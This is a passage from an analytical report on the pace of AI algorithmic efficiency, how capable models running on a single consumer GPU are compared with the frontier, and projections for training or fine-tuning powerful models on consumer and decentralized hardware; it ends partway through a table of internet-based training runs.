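If Anthropic's training compute was growing at a steady rate, better methods would have to account for even more than the table shows. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. However, some of the gain may come from models reasoning for longer, which increases the compute needed to run them.

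AI itself is the most obvious possible cause of the acceleration, since it now writes much of the code at leading labs and runs some of their experiments. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI assistance.

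This is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who could see that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

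### One speed-up per lab

A more ordinary explanation for Anthropic's acceleration may be that it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab's pace has doubled once, so the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace.

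The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models and reinforcement learning fits this explanation. It appears in three of the group's four measures of AI capability but not in the fourth, which is based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

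A third possibility is that Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model produced a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the trend lines on METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. With so few models, we can't tell from the graph how much of the change was a jump and how much was a lasting increase in pace.

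If reinforcement learning caused a single doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, that pace should now hold steady, but if AI assistance is the main cause, it should keep rising as the assistants improve. Reinforcement learning can't directly explain the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI measured that loss before any reinforcement learning.

Efficiency gains have probably sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate the new rate reliably. Very little of the evidence is about what someone outside those labs could do with published methods.

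### The compute behind past discoveries

Efficiency research also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether a new method works. If those tests need a large data centre, people with small hardware will depend on the big labs for new methods, and limits on chips would slow the whole field.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

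| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to relate tokens to one another | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a training run's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

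The researchers who invented the Transformer used one machine with eight chips. A single RTX 5090 has more than twice that machine's arithmetic speed, and at 40% utilisation it could repeat all the experiments in their paper in less than a week.

ZeRO arranges the same calculation more efficiently, so its inventors didn't need to finish training a model to see that it worked, but they did need many chips to test it. A quarter of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop.

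Barnett then asked how many of the discoveries would have been possible under various limits on compute. A cap on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s per developer, which together have about the same arithmetic speed as 38 RTX 5090s. Barnett concludes that compute caps would have to be very tight to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

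The requirements are rising quickly, though. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s would do that much computation in a month, and one RTX 5090 would need nearly 400 years. Barnett thinks caps at this level might then slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

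The counts cover only what researchers reported in the paper that introduced each method. They leave out failed experiments, which take up much of a leading lab's research compute, and later tests of whether the method still works in large models. They also leave out post-training and everything closed labs keep secret. On the other hand, the researchers may have used more compute than they needed. With less, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones earlier.

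Magic's experience suggests that small groups struggle to test at scale. The company says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro in a run that cost about $0.5 million and used around half of GPT-3's training compute. It attributes this to dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and data. But many changes that improved tiny models did not help big ones, and its early attempts to scale up kept failing. Magic developed its methods without a giant data centre, but even the $0.5 million run would take about 60 years on one RTX 5090.

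Magic's lead may also be smaller than the headline figure. Magic reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, appears to be 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. This would cut its lead on private code from 31-fold over K2 to about 12-fold over K3.

### Would progress continue on a fixed stock of chips?

The dispute about compute and research is sharpest over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a ratio:

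r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. With more efficient software, more AI researchers can run, and they achieve the next doubling sooner. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows.

Scale-dependent gains, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, are a reason to think that past data overstate r. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If developers discover the design and then greatly enlarge their training runs, they will measure a large efficiency gain, even though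 much of it came from the extra compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the gain would stay small.

Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

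On a logarithmic scale, the correction reduces the growth rate by about a quarter. Measuring every few months would make the correction smaller, because compute grows less between measurements. Whether a reduction of a quarter changes the forecast depends on the estimate of r. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which implies a slowdown. All these numbers are made up to illustrate the calculation, so they can't be used to judge the real size of the effect. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to work it out.

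The correction also misses part of the bottleneck argument. It tests the 2026 methods in a smaller run, but researchers found those methods with the compute available in 2026. A company limited to its 2025 chips might never have found them, because it couldn't have run the experiments that showed they worked. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, acknowledges that progress might be much slower if it depends on methods that only emerge at new scales.

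METR's findings at Anthropic rule out only the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which extra research effort is useless without faster growth in compute. Progress there doubled in pace even though growth in training compute did not speed up. METR also foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. But Anthropic's stock of chips was growing rapidly, so its experience can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Davidson still considers it very plausible that compute will limit the speed-up, perhaps to several times today's pace.

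The problem of scale is much less serious for someone who only wants a better small model, because they can test each idea at the size they intend to use. Barnett expects strict limits on compute would push researchers towards methods of this kind. AI agents can already do some of the work. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models worked without human help to make a small language model's training more efficient. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in under nine days, and the next best closed 54%. Many such improvements may fail in large models, as Magic found, but people could still use them in small ones.

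## How good are the models that run on a single consumer GPU?

What a single gaming card can do depends mostly on which published models fit in its memory.

### What fits in 32 GB

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, too much for the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. At four bits it needs 13.5 GB and fits easily. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at four bits, which would take sixteen of these cards. Alibaba has published a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. That model would need 1.2 TB at four bits.

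The card also needs room for the cache of the current conversation and for the software itself. Epoch AI uses this sum:

memory = 0.54 bytes × parameters + cache + overhead

Under these assumptions, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 22.2 GiB of memory: 13.6 GiB for the parameters, 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB of overhead. This just fits on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, or about 22.4 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters under the same assumptions.

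Long answers quickly use up the spare memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which by Epoch AI's estimate increases the cache to 15 GiB. The 27-billion-parameter model then needs 30.6 GiB, slightly more than the RTX 5090 has. Users can move part of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

### Fitting more ability into less memory

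Quantisation rounds the parameters. The software divides them into small blocks and allows 16 evenly spaced values in each, because four bits can distinguish only 16. If a block's values run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, a parameter of 0.034 becomes 0.03. Each block also stores its own step size, which is one reason Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.50.

Most of these rounding errors are small and partly cancel out, so a four-bit model usually performs nearly as well as the original. With fewer bits, the steps become coarser and the output gets worse. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running Alibaba's newest small model, lists versions that need from about 10 GB at one bit to 40.5 GB at eight bits. The four-bit versions need 20.5 to 24.7 GB.

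Distillation improves the small model itself. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a larger model can supply a probability for every possible token, such as 60% for "boat", 30% for "ship" and almost nothing for "cloud". The small model therefore learns more from each example. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, had 40% fewer parameters than the model it learned from but performed almost as well.

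Developers now often have the larger model write out its reasoning and train the small one on that text. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's version scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek's scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

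Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training data per active parameter in these models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla formulas recommend. Training a model of fixed size on 20 times the data takes 20 times the compute, which the developer pays for. The finished model needs no more memory, so people who download it benefit from the extra training without needing a larger GPU.

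Mixture-of-experts designs help less when memory is limited. For each token, a small part of the network called a router selects a few groups of parameters, called experts, and the other experts go unused. The next token may use different experts, so all of them must be stored. The table compares three of Alibaba's models from 2026, assuming exactly four bits per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for parameters | Arithmetic per token |
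|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 199 GB | 34 billion FLOP |
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 54 billion FLOP |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 GB | 6 billion FLOP |

Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than one with the same total number. So the design's main advantage on a single card is speed. Qwen4-35B-A3B generates more than 100 tokens a second on current consumer cards, according to the Spanish news agency Europa Press (2026).

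Qwen4-35B-A3B does save memory by keeping some of its parameters in a lookup table of short text patterns. The program running the model can leave this table on the computer's disk and read only the rows it needs for the current text. The download page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion parameters, 22 billion more than the model's name suggests, and most of the extra ones are in this table.

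Progress from all these methods has been fast. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), the founder of a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware, cites a study of 51 open models. The study found that the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months, which is about an 11-fold reduction a year. It tested pretrained models on five public benchmarks, so the rate may not hold for agents that have to complete long tasks.

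Osman forecast that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. The halving rate gives a similar date. GLM 5.2 is about 19 times as large as the biggest model that fits on the card, and a 19-fold reduction takes a little over four halvings, or 15 months.

### Epoch AI's measurement of the lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it took for a model that fits on one consumer GPU to match the best model in the world. It set a limit of 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. It searched two public leaderboards for the best open-weight models under the limit. Where possible, it used scores from independent testers, because developers' own scores tend to be slightly higher.

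Epoch AI fitted two straight lines for each of four measures, one through the best small models and one through the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
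| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI concluded that anyone with an RTX 5090 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored after its release in December 2024.

The four measures overlap, because the index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time. The lag is longest on the only measure based on user preferences. Small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. The best small model was 79 points behind in August 2025, so at those rates it would have overtaken the frontier in under two years. The trend has to slow down, because the frontier is by definition the best model of any size.

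Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI hasn't repeated the study, but the small Qwen models released since allow a rough check. The table pairs each with an earlier frontier model that scored similarly.

| Small model | Measure | Frontier model with a similar score | Time between releases |
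|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, February 2026 | Epoch AI's capability index | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |
| Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Grok 4, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months |

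On average the lag looks much the same as in 2025, but the four comparisons are not equally good. In the capability index that Epoch AI published in May, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was still slightly below o3, at 144.9 against 147.3, though the margins of error overlap. The GPQA Diamond score of 87.8% comes from Alibaba Cloud's own announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*. It is also a poor measure of the distance to the frontier, because the best models had almost reached the test's ceiling. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September for that reason. The SWE-bench Pro result is also mostly Alibaba's own work.

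The shortest estimate of the lag combines two sources. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 52. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 as the first closed model to reach 51 on almost the same version of the index. GLM 5.2 also scored 51, so on this index Osman's forecast for late 2027 had already come true by August 2026.

The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the best closed model was much wider on a harder version of the index two months later. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests, and questions that are private or whose answers are withheld now make up 60% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the old version, Qwen3.8-27B's score was only eight points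 below the best closed model's June score of 60.

Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December, improved on this with a score of 25. That is the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). It is still less than half the score of October's leader. Estimating how many months behind it is would require scores for older frontier models on the same tests.

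Some of the lag exists because even the best open-weight models, whatever their size, are behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the frontier model was not clearly better. The gap between those two days averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the frontier model. An earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025 found an average gap of three months.

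The gap is longer for some skills. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Closed labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the gap to the best models inside those labs is longer than any of these figures.

If open-weight models of any size were three months behind in 2025 and those that fit on one card were 6 to 12 months behind, the size limit accounted for roughly three to nine months of that lag.

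### Why the real gap may be longer

Small models may have dropped sharply on the new index because developers had tuned them to the old public tests. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks and considers such tuning a plausible reason. When Artificial Analysis changed its index, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12.

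But the new tests are also harder, which may separate large models from small ones even without any tuning. OpenAI's lightweight closed model, GPT-6 Luna, scores 28, only three points more than Qwen4-35B-A3B, which suggests that difficulty explains much of the drop. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 37, though neither company has published its model's size.

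Small models' abilities also vary a lot from task to task, which a single figure for their lag doesn't show. Nanbeige4.3-33B, from a Chinese recruitment company, has the same overall score as Qwen3.8-27B. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line, Nanbeige solves 30% of the tasks and Qwen solves 6%.

Factual knowledge is a more basic weakness, because a 13.5 GB file can't hold as many facts as the 1.2 TB file of Alibaba's largest open model, however well the smaller model is trained. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, Qwen4-35B-A3B answers 21% of the questions correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 17% and Nanbeige4.3-33B 12%. According to Osman's talk, Qwen3.6-27B beats the earlier table's 397-billion-parameter model on coding but loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

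Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but weaker models are probably worse at that too.

Scores also depend on what counts as success. Qwen3.6-27B fixes 77% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, where a fix counts if the program then passes its tests. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 15% on FrontierCode 2.0, where a change counts only if the software's maintainers would accept it. The benchmarks contain different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is a better guide for someone who hopes to give real programming work to a model on a home computer.

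Speed is less of a problem than it might seem. Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task on the new index, which takes about 15 minutes at 120 tokens a second, close to the maximum speed for a model of this size on an RTX 5090. Other small models take about as long on companies' servers. In December, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 10.2 minutes per task for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B and 14.5 minutes for Inkling 2 Mini.

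Memory is the bigger constraint on such tasks. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the model would need more than 80 GiB to cache all 110,000 tokens. Newer designs need a much smaller cache. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), Qwen4-35B-A3B combines linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, with sparse attention, which consults only some earlier tokens.

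Memory also limits how many copies can work at once. All copies on a card can share one set of parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache. With a 27-billion-parameter model loaded, an RTX 5090 has about 14 GiB left, enough for two caches of 8,000 tokens, although it has the computing power for about seven copies. Osman reports a similar number in practice, about two per card, with about 15 agents based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running in parallel on eight RTX 3090 cards.

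For questions with short, checkable answers, Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag still looks about right. For long tasks that an agent has to finish without help, the lag is probably more than a year, but the evidence for that is much thinner.

### What reasoning and search recover

Training small models to reason at length makes up for some of their weakness. Epoch AI's data include several small models from 2025 with and without this training. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's Phi 4 rose from 57.5% to 69% with it, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 45% to 64%. DeepSeek's distilled model rose from 47% to 62%, about as much as the top score among all models rose between February and September 2024.

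So reasoning can recover about half a year on this kind of question. It doesn't close the gap with current frontier models, because they reason at length too. Reasoning also uses a lot of tokens. Qwen3.8-27B generated 160 million tokens to complete the older version of the Artificial Analysis index, while the median for comparable models was 43 million. One RTX 5090 running a single copy at 120 tokens a second would need about 15 days to generate that many.

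Web search should help most with missing facts. Qwen4-35B-A3B is a good candidate because, when it can't answer correctly, it usually declines rather than giving a wrong answer. Out of 100 factual questions, it answers about 21 correctly, answers 16 wrongly and declines 63. If it searched the web whenever it would otherwise decline, and found the right page and drew the correct answer from it half the time, its accuracy would rise from 21% to about 52%.

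The 16 wrong answers would remain, since nothing would prompt the model to check them. The pages it reads also take up space in the cache. Search can't supply skill either, so a model that loses track of a task after 50 steps can still fail to finish it, even if it looks up the manual for every program it uses.

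## Could a powerful model be trained on consumer chips, and when?

Nobody can train a frontier model from scratch on a few gaming cards today. When that might change depends on how much more compute training needs than the cards can supply, and how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. The wait is shorter for someone who starts from a published model or can combine thousands of cards over the internet.

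### A projection for eight gaming cards

Suppose a small group owns eight RTX 5090s and can run them for six months. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per card, or about 2 × 10^14. At 40% utilisation for 180 days, which is 1.56 × 10^7 seconds, the cards perform

8 × (2 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (1.56 × 10^7) ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

One machine can handle a run of this size. The Chinchilla formulas give an optimum of about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 80 GB of the cards' combined 256 GB of memory. If each step covers a million tokens, the cards calculate for about 47 seconds, then exchange updates in only a second or so. At 575 watts per card, the run uses about 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

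For the frontier model, take a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is an illustrative figure, half the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. The eight cards fall short of it by a factor of 5,000. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of r each year, the formula from the earlier comparison of two developers gives the wait:

years = ln(5,000) / ln(r)

Cards also get faster. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has grown 36% a year, but most of those are data-centre chips. Gaming cards improve unevenly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the RTX 4090 was 132% faster than the RTX 3090 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, but the RTX 5090 was only 27% faster than the 4090. Together, these gains average about 28% a year between 2020 and early 2025. The last column of the table assumes 30% a year,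 so it divides by ln(1.3 × r) instead of ln(r).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with today's cards | Years with cards that get 30% faster each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 | 12.8 |
| 3-fold | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Faster cards make a big difference only if methods improve slowly. Choosing a larger frontier run as the target, such as Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would lengthen the wait by only 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, and by one year if they improve tenfold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the RTX 5090 does twice as fast, would save about eight months at the threefold rate.

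All these dates are for matching one of today's models, and the most powerful models will have advanced by then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. If that continued for the 3.7 years in the tenfold row, the largest runs would grow about 280-fold, and the same eight cards would fall short of them by a factor of 1.4 million instead of 5,000. Better methods don't close this gap, because the developers of the largest models can use them too.

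### Which rate fits a small run?

The evidence from small runs suggested that efficiency improves about 1.5- to 2-fold a year for someone who trains from scratch on public, human-written text. At that rate, it would take 12 to 21 years before eight of today's cards could catch up, or 9 to 13 years if cards keep improving. Someone who can train on the outputs of much larger models might gain six- or sevenfold a year and wait between four and five years.

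The tenfold and sixtyfold rates fit this case poorly because they come mostly from developers with far more than 10^22 FLOP available, and from only a few years of data. MIRI's overall estimate of 20-fold was a forecast for the following year. Eight cards would catch up in less than three years at that pace, but only if it lasted that long.

A 5,000-fold reduction is also very large compared with what researchers have observed for any one capability. Seven years after GPT-2, Nanochat matched it with roughly 40 times less compute, and at that pace a 5,000-fold reduction would take 16 years. The MIT study of individual inventions found a 3,360-fold gain over 11 years for runs of almost exactly this size, but most of it came from the switch to Transformers, which everyone has already made. Another gain of this size would probably require another invention as important as the Transformer, and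 nobody knows when one will come.

Some other gains happen only once, such as removing junk from a dataset. Below some size, a training run also doesn't process enough text. Marin, an open research project, is training a model on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The 320 billion tokens in the eight-card run are less than 2% of that. Better methods can help a model learn more from each page, but not from pages it never processes.

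The projection also assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which is too high for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that generating the model's attempts takes more chip time than computing the updates, even though it takes less arithmetic, because memory speed limits text generation.

Some evidence suggests a shorter wait. Magic's run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining loss took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Eight cards fall short of that by a factor of 15, a gap that would close in two and a half years if it shrank threefold a year. But a small group would first have to reproduce Magic's methods, and the model would still need all of its post-training.

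AI systems that do research could speed up progress for everyone, including people with little hardware, but nobody has enough data to estimate how much they would speed up small training runs. About a decade seems a reasonable central guess for when a powerful model could be trained from scratch on eight consumer cards, though five years or twenty wouldn't be surprising.

### Starting from a published model

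The group would need far less computing power if it downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it. Pretraining the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples requires 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the eight cards more than 130 years. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take them a little over two days.

The two-day figure relies on a common shortcut. The program stores the published parameters at four bits, leaves them unchanged, and trains a small set of extra parameters alongside them. It still has to carry the error back through every layer, but it doesn't need to work out how each published parameter contributed to it. Training therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N, and a billion tokens take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The memory needed also falls from 480 GB to not much more than the 15 GB the model occupies.

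A thorough fine-tuning takes longer but can still be feasible on consumer chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 14.8 billion. The fine-tuning took 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1.3% as much compute as the pretraining. Eight RTX 5090s could do that much arithmetic in under four months, though they would need the same shortcut to fit the model in memory.

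If fine-tuning takes 1% of the compute of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, the shortfall drops from 5,000-fold to 50-fold. The wait then falls from 7.8 years to 3.6 at threefold a year, and from 3.7 years to 1.7 at tenfold. But 1% is too low for a model that learns to reason through long reinforcement learning. At 17%, the share in the earlier example, the shortfall is 850-fold and the wait at threefold a year is about six years. A model of that size also wouldn't fit on eight cards, so the group would fine-tune a smaller one, which it can do today.

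Fine-tuning can improve a model a lot, as it did when DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's reasoning. It helps less with knowledge, because it mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. The power of the group's final model therefore depends mainly on the quality of the model somebody else has published.

This matters for judging whether a published model is safe. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if the original couldn't.

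A person can fine-tune a model that is too large for their own computer's memory. BigScience's *Petals* lets someone with one consumer GPU load part of a model and use other volunteers' computers for the rest. It can run and fine-tune open models with up to 405 billion parameters, but it is slow, generating at most six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How to train over slow connections

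Volunteers could also pool their cards to pretrain a new model. But in ordinary training all the chips combine their updates after every step, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre.

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The model has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so sending and receiving one full 32-bit update would take about eight days. At that rate, the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

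A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, gets around this by exchanging updates much less often:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the training text.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for a number of steps, H, which might be 100.
3. Each one calculates how far its parameters have moved and uploads the changes.
4. The software averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model, and everyone starts the next round from there.

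Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ_r for participant r's parameters at the end of it. In the version that Lidin and colleagues used, the new shared parameters are

θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r)

where α sets the size of the step. If α is 1, this is just the average of all the participants' models. The original DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

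Exchanging updates every H steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

The copies drift apart while they train separately, so their average is usually a little worse than a model whose chips had stayed synchronised. The problem grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. This is only a rough guide, because no experiment has come close to 10,000 participants. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats poorer averaging as the method's drawback, but cites earlier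 work in which the method could match or beat ordinary training with the same amount of compute.

Participants can also compress what they send. Lidin and colleagues divide the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes eventually get sent. Participants also exchange updates only every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction in traffic to more than 4,000-fold.

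None of this helps if the model doesn't fit on a participant's hardware. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a single RTX 5090 can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters. Larger models have to be split, with one computer running the first few layers and passing its results to the next. The computers must communicate at every step, but this gets easier as models grow. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passing between computers but quadruples the calculation on each one.

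Reinforcement learning is the type of training best suited to scattered machines. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each computer can do alone, even if its copy of the model is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the parameters. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in very large future runs would go to such attempts and to synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

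### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, was by their account the largest pretraining run yet done over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. A validator program checked whether each participant's updates improved the model and left out those that looked careless or dishonest.

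The table compares it with other runs over the internet. The FLOP figures come from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s |
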